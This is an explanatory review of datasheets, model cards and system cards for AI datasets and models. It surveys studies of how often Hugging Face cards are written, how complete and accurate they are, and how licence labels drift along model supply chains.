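# Do datasheets, model cards and system cards change what AI developers do?

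## What are datasheets, model cards and system cards, and how are they meant to change behaviour?

Datasheets, model cards and system cards are documents that describe how people made a dataset, an AI model or an AI product, what it is for and where it fails. Researchers proposed datasheets and model cards in 2018, when datasets and models often came with little written information. The largest AI companies now publish system cards, or something close to them, alongside their new models. The original researchers hoped that writers would take more care if they had to answer hard questions about their own work, and that readers would stop using datasets and models for unsuitable jobs. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) still judged the effect on practice largely unknown.

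### Datasheets

Most AI models learn from a dataset, a large collection of examples such as texts, images or records. Faults in the dataset pass into the model. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) compared such a fault to a bad capacitor, which can upset a whole circuit. Electronics makers issue a datasheet with every component, however simple, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues wanted every dataset to come with one too. They circulated a first draft of the paper in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021.

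A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. It is mainly meant to make the dataset's creators reflect carefully on their work, including their assumptions and the harm that might follow. It is also meant to give users enough information to choose a dataset well and avoid misusing it by accident. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read every question before they collect any data, while they can still change the plan.

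Gebru and colleagues based some of the datasheet's design on trials with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread those questions among the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no, and after outside lawyers had read a draft, they replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones. They acknowledged that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, that nobody can foresee every use, and that answering the questions takes time and may expose a company to legal risk.

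An invented case shows what a filled-in document looks like. Suppose a city housing office wants software that sorts tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. Its datasheet might contain these entries, one from each group:

- *Motivation:* The housing office built this dataset to train software that sorts repair requests by urgency. The city paid for it.
- *Composition:* 60,000 written requests from 2022 to 2024, each with the label "urgent" or "routine". Telephone requests, about a third of the total, are missing. Most tenants over 70 telephone.
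- *Collection process:* Tenants typed the requests into a web form. Nobody asked them to consent to the use of their words in training software.
- *Preprocessing:* A script removed names and flat numbers. Two clerks labelled each request, and a supervisor settled the 7% on which they disagreed.
- *Uses:* Do not use this dataset to judge tenants' conduct.
- *Distribution:* Other city departments may have it on request.
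- *Maintenance:* The data team adds new requests every January.

A gap like the one in the second entry might change somebody's plans. A team that noticed it early could transcribe some telephone calls. Another city, with mostly elderly tenants, could look for different data.

### Model cards

A model card is a short document, one to two pages in the original proposal, about one trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format in response to faults that came to light only after release. Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted buyers and developers to be able to compare models for such faults before choosing one.

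Mitchell and colleagues' model card has nine sections. Four cover model details, intended use (including uses the developers advise against), training data and evaluation data. Under "factors", developers list the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and under "metrics", the measures they chose and why. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats. The most demanding section is "quantitative analyses", where developers break down test results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. When Mitchell and colleagues did this for a smile detector, they found that many of the older men it marked as smiling were not.

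Mitchell and colleagues' other worked example is a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. This is a weaker argument for the card than it looks, because users had reported the problem and the developers had worked on it before there was a card. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams that routinely write cards might find such faults sooner, which is plausible, but this example can't test it.

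The housing office's model card might include:

- *Intended use:* Ordering the queue that a human dispatcher works through. Not for closing any request without a human decision.
- *Factors:* Whether the tenant writes in a first or second language; length of the message.
- *Metrics:* The share of urgent requests that the model marks as routine.
- *Quantitative analyses:* 5% of urgent requests overall; 4% from tenants writing in their first language; 14% from those writing in a second; 22% from those writing in a second language and using fewer than ten words.
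- *Caveats:* The team has not tested the model on transcribed telephone calls.

Somebody has to run the test to get the 14% figure, so answering that section honestly takes much more work than writing a sentence on ethics.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writer's honesty, and they recommend outside audits as well. They intend the card to accompany a model after a review has found that the likely benefits outweigh the risks. Under that plan, the decision to release comes before the card, which matters to anyone hoping a card will stop a risky release.

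### System cards

A system card is a longer report on a released AI model or product, including its safety tests and safeguards. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to researchers at Meta, who called it system-level transparency. They compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. Much of what a user experiences, and much of the risk, depends on the filters, interface and connected tools around the model. Fakier, in *System Cards Go Hard*, says the first system card may have been the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and that one for the language model GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

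Today's cards are much longer than two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is 212 pages long. The two products are the same model with different safeguards, which are stricter for the general public and looser for vetted organisations. A card about the model alone would miss this difference. Anthropic reports tests in seven areas, including cyberattack skills, resistance to misuse, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and general capabilities. The account of training data takes up less than a page and leaves most of a datasheet's questions unanswered. Outside testers also examined the model, and Anthropic says it considered their findings when deciding whether to launch.

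Companies revise these documents after release. OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Other parts change little from one card to the next. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new Anthropic card, saw no meaningful differences between the latest summary of training and earlier ones (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

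Companies use these names loosely. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that Google mostly publishes model cards, that Microsoft issues "transparency notes" with much the same function, and that Meta has 22 system cards explaining to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. The stated aims have shifted too. For dataset creators, Gebru and colleagues put reflection first. On *Deployment safety*, the page where OpenAI collects its cards, the company describes the purpose as sharing its technical safety work with readers, including test results, the risks it measures and its improvements over time, and does not mention reflection by the people who write the cards.

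For the housing office, the product consists of the model plus a translation step, a web page and some fixed rules. Its system card might include:

- *Safeguards:* Any request that mentions gas, smoke or flooding goes straight to a dispatcher, whatever the model's score.
- *Product test:* With translation switched on, the share of missed urgent requests from second-language writers falls from 14% to 8%.
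- *Adversarial test:* Testers added alarming words to routine requests to jump the queue. They succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts, and in 9 of 100 after the team changed the product.
- *Release:* The office will start in two districts and keep manual sorting everywhere else for six months.

Suppose the office delayed its launch because of those 31 successes. The adversarial test would have caused the delay, and the card would have contributed only if nobody would have run the test, or heard of the result, without it. It is also hard to tell what real system cards contribute, since companies have reasons to test their models whether or not they publish a report.

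### Four routes to better outcomes

Proposals for AI documentation have multiplied since 2018, each with its own account of why documentation should help. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies and sorts the reasoning into four "theories of change", or ways a document might lead to better outcomes.

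The most familiar way these documents are meant to change behaviour is by informing readers. A developer who learns what a model is for and how its makers gathered the data can judge whether it suits the job. The document may also reveal a legal obstacle, such as data collected without consent, before anyone spends months training on it.

Documentation might also help teams communicate. No single group oversees an AI product from start to finish, and engineers, designers and lawyers use different vocabularies. Even a document with little detail could help if it starts the right conversation. Winecoff and Bogen cite research in which practitioners skimmed the existing documentation and then arranged a meeting, better prepared to ask questions.

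Ethical reflection is the route to behaviour change closest to the original datasheet proposal. Readers may start to think about harm when they consult a datasheet, and writers may do so because the template requires them to answer relevant questions, such as those about sensitive personal information.

Finally, documentation could improve development as a whole. People who must justify a choice in writing may choose more carefully, and a record of failed attempts helps the next team avoid repeating them. Documentation also helps newcomers learn how the organisation works and gives auditors material to examine. This route is the hardest to test, because each benefit is small, the benefits are spread across many parts of the work, and organisations tend to adopt other good practices at the same time.

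Winecoff and Bogen write that evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes is limited. Their classification of the studies helps explain why. In their table, 26 of the 37 frameworks, including datasheets and model cards, have been evaluated only by feasibility analysis, in which someone fills in the template for a real or hypothetical dataset or model to show that it can be done. Another four have no evaluation at all.

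They sort the empirical work into three kinds:

- Artefact studies examine published documents, such as the cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The table lists 4.
- Laboratory studies put practitioners in a controlled setting and give them a task. The table lists 11.
- Workplace studies look at what practitioners do in their own jobs. The table lists 7.

The table lists 21 studies and the text counts 22 because one study belongs to two kinds. Most of the findings come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a team improved after it began writing documentation. Winecoff and Bogen also picked papers for their relevance and stopped when new ones added no new themes. The counts therefore describe their sample, and the balance may differ in the wider literature. Still, with 37 templates and about 20 studies of their use, researchers have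 put more effort into designing templates than into testing them.

### From writing to action

Informing readers can fail at any of six steps. Someone must write the document, fill in the parts that matter and get them right. Someone else must then read it, understand it and do something differently. A change of behaviour looks different at each step.

| Link | What would count as a change of behaviour | What could show it |
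|---|---|---|
| Written | A team documents a dataset or model that it would otherwise have released without documentation | Counts before and after a new rule or prompt, with a comparison group |
| Complete | Writers track down a missing fact or run a test that they would have skipped | Artefact studies for the text; observation or interviews for the extra work |
| Accurate | Writers check their answers and correct them when the model or dataset changes | Comparison of the document with the thing it describes |
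| Read | Someone opens the document before choosing a dataset or model | Usage records; observation at work |
| Understood | The reader can state correctly what the model is for and where it fails | Laboratory tests |
| Acted on | The reader picks another model, adds a safeguard or delays a release, and would not have done so otherwise | Experiments; comparison of similar decisions with and without documentation |

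A count of documents is evidence about only the first link, and it can mislead even there. Hugging Face labels the introductory text file of every hosted model "Model Card" and, as Bhat and colleagues point out, does not check what the file contains, so a developer can have a model card there without having heard of the proposal. Even a real increase in careful documents might come from teams that were already careful and have started documenting their work.

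Losses also accumulate along the chain. Take 100 models with cards and suppose, for illustration, that four in five get through each of the five remaining links. Then 80 cards are complete, 64 of those are also accurate, about 51 are read, 41 are understood and 33 lead a reader to act. About two thirds of the cards therefore have no effect on readers, even though each link succeeds 80% of the time. This calculation treats an inaccurate card as merely useless, but a reader who trusts a wrong figure may make a worse choice than one who never opened the card.

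Writing a datasheet can prompt its writers to change the dataset even if nobody else reads it. If the housing office's team reads the question about missing groups, realises that its data leave out the oldest tenants and starts transcribing telephone calls, the dataset has changed before the datasheet reaches any reader. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because a script that fills in the answers gives nobody a reason to stop and think. Winecoff and Bogen note that automatic entries save time and are easier to keep up to date. A company that wants readers to have current facts and writers to reflect may have to automate some sections and leave others to people.

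When a datasheet is written also matters. Gebru and colleagues illustrated their proposal with datasheets for two well-known datasets that other researchers had released in 2004 and 2007. These examples show that the questions can be answered, but they could not show whether the questions prompt creators to reflect while they collect data, because collection had ended more than a decade earlier.

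To test whether the questions prompt reflection, a researcher has to observe what writers planned before they saw the questions and what they changed afterwards. Published documents are a poor guide to this, and they show nothing when a team reads the questions, reconsiders and abandons its dataset. That team has changed its behaviour as much as any proposer of datasheets could want, but it leaves no datasheet.

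## How often is documentation written, and how much of it is filled in?

Researchers can count only published documentation, and most have counted it on Hugging Face. In 2022 and early 2023, fewer than half of the models there had a card, and fewer than a third of the datasets had a card that wasn't empty. Most model cards described training, but few described the model's limitations. The most downloaded models and datasets had much fuller cards than the rest. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show no clear overall improvement.

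### Counting the cards

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) made the earliest of three large counts, on 4 July 2022, and left out empty cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted models on 1 October 2022. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) counted datasets on 16 March 2023 and also left out empty cards.

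| Date | On Hugging Face | With a card | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 55,280 models | 21,902 | 39.62% |
| July 2022 | 6,758 datasets | 1,925 | 28.48% |
| October 2022 | 74,970 models | 32,111 | 42.8% |
| March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | 7,433 | 30.9% |

Liang and colleagues give the October share as 44.2% in their text but 42.8% under one of their charts. The lower figure matches their counts.

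In March 2023, 14,011 datasets (58.2%) had a card file, but 6,578 of those files were empty. Counting the empty files would make the share of documented datasets look nearly twice as high as it was.

Most of the models and datasets that people upload lack a card, but most of those they download have one. Models with cards drew 90.5% of all model downloads, and datasets with non-empty cards drew 95.0% of dataset downloads. These high shares depend on a small number of developers, because downloads are extremely uneven. Yang and colleagues found that 82 datasets accounted for 80% of dataset downloads.

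The number of accounts is a better measure than the number of downloads of whether developers write documentation at all. The 32,111 model cards came from 6,392 of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded a model, so about 69% of uploaders had published no card. Among accounts with datasets, about 75% had no card or only empty ones.

### What the cards leave out

Liang and colleagues then measured which sections appeared in the 32,111 model cards and, separately, in the 100 whose models had the most downloads.

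| Section | Fill rate, all cards | Fill rate, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These percentages cover only models that have cards. If models without a card had no information about limitations or evaluation anywhere on their page, only about 7.5% of all models on Hugging Face had a limitations section in October 2022, and 6.6% had an evaluation section.

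The sections that existed often lacked detail. Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences in each section by topic and found warnings about misuse in 8.1% of the sections on uses. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group recommended in the original proposal. In the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for instance that the model was not meant for production or that third parties bore responsibility for the risks, compared with 11.6% across all cards. Readers may learn very little about where a model fails from these disclaimers, which protect the developer.

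Software wrote most of the 639 environmental sections. In 542 of them, the text matched the standard wording of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and part of its card automatically. Without those 542, the fill rate would have been about 0.3%. The tools may have given readers useful figures, but their text isn't evidence that the developers considered energy use.

Reading model cards by hand gives a worse result than searching them by computer. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues drew 378 cards at random, and two of the researchers checked whether each section contained what its heading described. A section on intended use appeared in 52.4% of the cards, but in 31% of the cards it was empty, so only about 21% had any text there. For training data, 57.7% of cards had the section and 30.2% had it empty. We would expect this pattern if a template or tool had added the headings and nobody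 had filled them in. Only one of the 378 cards (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats. One card with neither section was for a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president.

Dataset cards had similar gaps. In a random sample of 321 cards, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found content in 68% of the sections describing the dataset and 67% of those on its structure. Only 17% of the sections on how the dataset was made had content, as did 9% of those on considerations in using it, such as bias and social impact. Only 18% of the cards identified who had produced the source data, 12% who had labelled it, and 41% gave a licence. The datasheet proposal treated these facts as basic, and a dataset's creator usually knows them without any research.

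Even in the 100 most downloaded dataset cards, Yang and colleagues found that the considerations section, which covers bias and social impact, made up only 2.1% of the words. They also had five people score 150 randomly chosen cards on a scale up to 5. The dataset description scored highest, at 2.92, while preprocessing scored 1.21 and guidance on use 1.14.

### How researchers measure completeness

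The most common method for large collections is keyword detection. Liang and colleagues searched the headings and text of each card for words that mark a topic, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. A computer can do this for 32,000 cards, but it makes two kinds of mistake. A search for "limitation" would miss a developer's statement that a model "struggles with long sentences", and it might count a topic that a card mentions only in passing. Liang and colleagues report that their keywords assigned a topic to 89.51% of sections and treat this as a sign that the method is reliable, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those topics were correct. They also removed tables before analysing the text, so they could have missed a results table that had no recognisable heading.

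Yang and colleagues used a stricter test for dataset cards. They looked for the exact section titles in Hugging Face's template and checked that each had content beneath it. This avoids false matches but lowers the score of any card that uses different titles. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section titles in 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documentation of five leading models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 titles, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A card with a low score may therefore still contain the information, under titles that aren't in the template.

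People can recognise information under any title, but they are slow and they disagree. When Bhat and colleagues tried to judge how well documents described a model, their raters disagreed so much that the team switched to yes-or-no questions about whether the information was present. Even then, agreement in the second round of testing was only 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree. After the team clarified the three most disputed questions, agreement on those was 0.73. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues reported 0.79 for model cards and 0.91 for dataset cards.

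All of these methods record whether a statement is present, not whether it is true. A developer who writes "this model has no known biases" without doing any testing gets the same credit as one who spent a month looking for them.

### Does the label "model card" make a difference?

Bhat and colleagues compared documents that carry the name "model card" with ordinary documentation. Their collection of 132 came from four sources:

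- 50 model cards on Hugging Face, all for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month;
- 24 project pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, whose developers had adopted the model card format;
- 28 model cards for companies' commercial models;
- 30 GitHub pages for models that made no mention of model cards, as a baseline.

The researchers turned the original proposal into 22 questions, such as whether the document explains when to use the model, whether it describes the test data and whether it supports its ethical claims with concrete measurements. One of the researchers then answered all 22 questions for every document.

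For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained the information. The exceptions were the questions about the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of input it was built for. Of the documents, 35% included some discussion of bias or ethics and 32% listed unsuitable uses. Fewer than 10% described any process for dealing with ethical problems, and fewer than 10% gave measurements.

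Companies' cards ranked first on 11 questions and the GitHub model cards on eight. On average, the Hugging Face cards were no fuller than the baseline GitHub pages. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed bias or ethics, and Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 for the developers. Hugging Face had also published lessons on writing model cards, but neither the lessons nor the "model card" label seems to have made much difference to what the cards contained.

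The better results for GitHub and companies are harder to interpret because those developers chose the format themselves, and people who choose a demanding format might have written good documentation anyway. The comparison is also rough because the baseline covers only three kinds of task (object detection, sentiment analysis and face generation), while the Hugging Face sample covers many.

A card could also get a "yes" for giving very little information. One Hugging Face card got a "yes" for describing its model's expected input because it called the model a Dutch version of BERT, a widely used language model. A reader could infer that the input should be Dutch text, but not whether the model suits news, reviews or transcribed speech. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images got the same "yes" for giving the exact image size, the smallest object the model can detect and a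 warning about dark scenes.

The scores understate what a determined reader could find. Bhat and colleagues did not follow links to papers unless the document explained what was there, and 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key points. They argue that a model card should be short and complete in itself. That is a fair reading of the model card proposal, but a developer who wrote a careful paper and a one-line card was not careless in the same way as one who wrote nothing.

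### Forms get filled in

Comparing Hugging Face with other platforms shows how much a website's design affects documentation. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They checked each dataset's download page against a checklist based largely on the datasheet questions. The paper first appeared at a 2023 conference, so the data are older than its 2025 posting date suggests.

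Very few of the 100 dataset pages had more than half of the expected information. Tasks the dataset had already been used for appeared on 95% of pages, and the number of entries on 90%. Information on how the data was collected appeared on 53%, how it was cleaned and labelled on 39%, who funded it on 6%, and which uses it was unsuitable for on 2%. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information on whether those people had consented.

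The rates for some items varied widely between platforms. Every dataset on OpenML and UC Irvine had a licence, compared with 68% on Kaggle and 48% on Hugging Face. Information about missing values appeared for all of the OpenML datasets and none of those on Hugging Face. Guidance on how to divide the data for training and testing appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and 12% or less of those on the other platforms. Rondina and colleagues attribute many of these differences to the platforms' forms, since an item is usually present if the platform has a field for it and usually missing otherwise.

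The platforms host different datasets, so the form may not explain the whole difference, but gaps this large are hard to explain without it. This is some of the best evidence that a prompt changes what people publish. The effect is clearest for short facts such as a licence or a count, some of which a platform can work out automatically. It is less clear whether a box marked "unsuitable uses" would produce careful thought or a stock sentence. Hugging Face's dataset template has sections on bias and social impact, but most of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read had nothing in those sections.

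Popular datasets also tend to be old, which may have lowered the scores. None of the 50 datasets from OpenML and UC Irvine had been updated since the start of 2021. Their creators may never have heard of datasheets, although someone could have added the missing information later.

In a smaller study, *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) compared the documentation of nine voice datasets and interviewed 13 practitioners. They found the descriptions too fragmented and varied for practitioners to compare datasets. One interviewee needed to know the balance of male and female speakers, but sometimes had to search the recordings for it and sometimes never found it.

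### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face has grown so fast that the counts from 2022 describe a small fraction of today's site. *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*, by Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues, reports on model tags collected between February 2024 and March 2025, as the number of models rose from about 0.5 million to more than 1.4 million. At most about a third of models had a licence tag, very few named a dataset, and almost half had no downloads. Information missing from the tags may still appear in the card's text, but search filters won't pick it up.

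In *Mapping Transparency of Open-Source AI Models*, Li, Kang and Jiang (2025) scored thousands of Hugging Face models on 16 indicators, using fixed rules for the tags and a language model to help classify the text. Most models disclosed only minimal information, and a small group had comprehensive documentation.

Mamirov and colleagues report much higher figures. They rated each topic in their 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how the model arrives at its outputs. The researchers say the cards span diverse model types, sizes and uses, but they don't explain how they picked them. Hugging Face has more than a million models,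 so a sample in which over 90% of cards report evaluation metrics probably leans heavily towards well-known ones.

Even good cards score low against a much stricter standard. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates and existing model cards. They then examined five cards that earlier researchers had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. They counted a requirement as covered if at least one card in the group met it. Even by this generous count, the praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements and the trending cards covered 11. Nearly all ten cards stated an intended use, but none explained how users could understand the model's predictions. The original model card template covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so part of the shortfall comes from requirements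 it never included.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) is the largest recent measurement. It covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2,942,466. A program searched each model's page, produced an "AI bill of materials" (a machine-readable list of the model's components, data, licence and known limits), and scored the list out of 100.

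The average score was 54.31, which sounds as though the documentation were half complete. It is much less complete than that. Every list earned 20 points for required entries such as the name and version of the file format, and no model scored below 46.6. The part of the score that depends on model card content is worth 30 points, and the average model earned 19.5% of it, or just under six. The rates for individual items are more informative:

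- 73.14% of the lists had a licence;
- 39.35% named a dataset;
- 25.40% gave training settings;
- 16.74% had technical limitations;
- 9.76% had a safety risk assessment;
- 0.22%, or 211 models, had a description that went beyond placeholder text.

Several other items, including intended use and ethical considerations, scored exactly zero. Bhat and colleagues found intended uses in more than half of their documents, so it is very unlikely that none of the 97,940 models listed any. The program probably failed to recognise the text, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method may affect which fields appear. The 0.22% figure for meaningful descriptions may have the same problem. The figures for licences and datasets are more reliable because Hugging Face has standard tags for both.

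Some of the better results may also come from counting one developer's work many times. A large share of the 269 models with the highest score, 68.7, are converted copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. If the person who made a copy also copied the original card, one careful card would be counted again with each copy.

### Do popular models have fuller cards?

Studies disagree on whether popular models and datasets have more complete cards. Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 39% of the top 100 model cards and 17.4% of all model cards. Yang and colleagues found all five recommended sections in 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between 20 cards from Hugging Face's top 100 and 30 from lower down. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues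 compared the more and less downloaded halves of their samples. They found mostly moderate differences in several sections of the model cards, but no significant differences in the dataset cards.

The studies disagree largely because they compared different models. All 50 of Bhat and colleagues' Hugging Face models had more than 5,000 downloads a month, so the comparison left out obscure models, which have the poorest documentation. The sample was also too small to detect a moderate gap. Liang and colleagues' figures imply that 39% of the top 100 cards and about 20% of the next 900 have a limitations section. At those rates, one would expect about eight of Bhat and colleagues' 20 top cards and six of the other 30 to include the section, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

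Splitting a sample in half causes a different problem, because it could hide a large difference between the most downloaded datasets and the rest. In a random sample of 321 of the 1,925 dataset cards, only about 17 would come from the 100 most downloaded datasets. The other 140 or so cards in the "popular" half would belong to datasets with far fewer users. For models, card length falls more gradually with popularity. The average card had 521 words in the top 100, 384 in the top 1,000, 288 in the top 5,000 and 191 across all cards.

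More popular models tend to have more complete cards, especially at the extremes, but popularity isn't necessarily the cause. Research groups that publish a paper have material ready for a card, and their models may attract users for other reasons. Two thirds of the top 100 model cards had a citation section, compared with 14.4% of all cards. The 2026 data also fit this explanation. Cards listed technical limitations for 49.04% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.16% of models with neither. A fuller card may also attract users, a possibility that Liang and colleagues tested in a separate experiment on downloads. Popular models sometimes get their cards from someone other than their developers, as Hugging Face's staff have shown.

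### Is coverage rising or falling?

Between July 2022 and March 2023, the share of datasets with a non-empty card rose only from 28.48% to 30.9%. The number of documented datasets nearly quadrupled, from 1,925 to 7,433, but the total number of datasets grew almost as fast.

Liang and colleagues estimated that, allowing for the type of model, the fill rate for the training section of model cards rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week. The rate for limitations fell by nearly 0.3 points a week, which would add up to about seven points in half a year, and the rate for evaluation fell more slowly. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so an influx of casual uploads could have lowered these two rates even if established developers were documenting their models as carefully as before.

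None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 repeats the 2022 method, and the choice of sample and method can swamp any real change. The share of documents that cover limits, risks or ethics runs from almost none to well over half:

| Study | Documents | Method | Share covering the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random model cards, 2022 | Reading by hand | Ethical considerations 0.3%; caveats 0.3% |
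| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 model cards, 2022 | Keywords | Limitations 17.4% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents from four sources | 22 questions, by hand | Ethics or bias 35%; unsuitable uses 32% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 model cards, 2025 | Three-level rating | Bias about 60%; unsuitable uses about 60% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Automatic extraction | Technical limitations 16.74%; ethical considerations 0% |

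The licence figures for different years can't be compared to find a trend, because they cover different sets of models. In 2024 and early 2025, a third or fewer of all models had a licence tag, including the half that nobody had downloaded. In 2026, 73.14% of models with more than 100 downloads had a licence.

The figures for limitations are just as easy to misread, because the 2022 figure of 17.4% is a share of model cards, while the 2026 figure of 16.74% is a share of models. As a share of all models, the 2022 figure is about 7.5%, and on that basis the rate has more than doubled. Some or all of that increase may come from the 2026 sample, which excludes the least-used models, and these tend to have the poorest documentation.

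## Is what the documentation says accurate?

Researchers have checked far fewer cards for accuracy than for completeness. The best evidence concerns licences, the terms on which other people may use a dataset or model. A hand check of 462 datasets that Hugging Face labelled as open to commercial use confirmed the label for only 176. Readers can seldom verify test scores, because developers leave out the settings they used, and researchers have hardly checked descriptions of training data. Language models can now write fairly accurate cards for well-documented models, but there is probably little information for them to work from on the models that most need a card.

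### Why accuracy is harder to study

A researcher can tell from a card alone whether it has a section on training data, but checking whether that section is true also requires the training data or a reliable record of it. Checking the housing office's figure of 14% would require the model, the test requests and the exact test settings, and developers seldom publish all of these. Pepe and colleagues (2024) examined how Hugging Face models document training data, bias and licences, but they too mainly found missing information rather than errors.

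Licences are easier to check than statements about limitations or bias, because a dataset's licence often appears in several places and a computer can compare the labels across hundreds of thousands of pages. Most published error rates therefore concern licences, and they may not be a good guide to how often cards are wrong about limitations or bias.

### Licence labels against the creators' own terms

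The most careful check is *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023). It traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models (train an existing model further for a particular purpose). For each dataset, annotators searched papers and web pages for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. They then compared what they found with the labels on Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their data and software.

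| Site | Labelled as open to commercial use | Confirmed | Creators' terms were stricter | No licence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 122 (26%) | 164 (35%) |
| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 58 (11%) | 112 (22%) |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 7 (2%) | 31 (9%) |

A company that trusted Hugging Face's label for commercial use would have broken the dataset creators' stated terms about one time in four. The usual cause seems to be that people uploading a dataset mistook the licence on the accompanying code for the licence on the data.

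Longpre and colleagues also found that Hugging Face's licence category matched theirs for only 35% of the datasets. But about three quarters of the mismatches were blanks on Hugging Face where the annotators had found a licence, so the information was missing rather than wrong. Five large collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, so a few people's habits could have a big effect on the rates.

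Even a licence label that matches the creator's wishes may lack the documents that give it legal force. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with common permissive licences, which allow almost any use provided that people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing for 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same study. Most of these developers probably meant what the label said, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on the label alone.

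### Licences that change along the way

Developers on Hugging Face often build on each other's models. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker compared the licences of 274,104 pairs of parent and child models from July 2024. The licences differed in 66,460 pairs (24%). In nearly a third of these, the parent had a licence but the child had none. Later models in the line restored a lost licence only 15.9% of the time.

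Many licences let a developer release a modified version on other terms, so a difference in licence isn't always an error. Stalnaker avoids the word "inconsistency" for this reason. The direction of change is more worrying. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that licences tend to loosen as developers fine-tune one model from another, sometimes against the parent's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models into software and found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

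*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the longest chains, tracing 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to an application. "Share-alike" terms, which require people to release adaptations on the same terms, were on the dataset in 15,678 chains and still on the application in 739 of them (4.7%). Permissive terms survived in 95.1% of the chains that began with them. This higher rate doesn't show that developers took care to preserve the terms, because about 91% of the application licences in the 2025 study were permissive. A developer who picked the usual licence without looking at the dataset would preserve permissive terms nearly every time.

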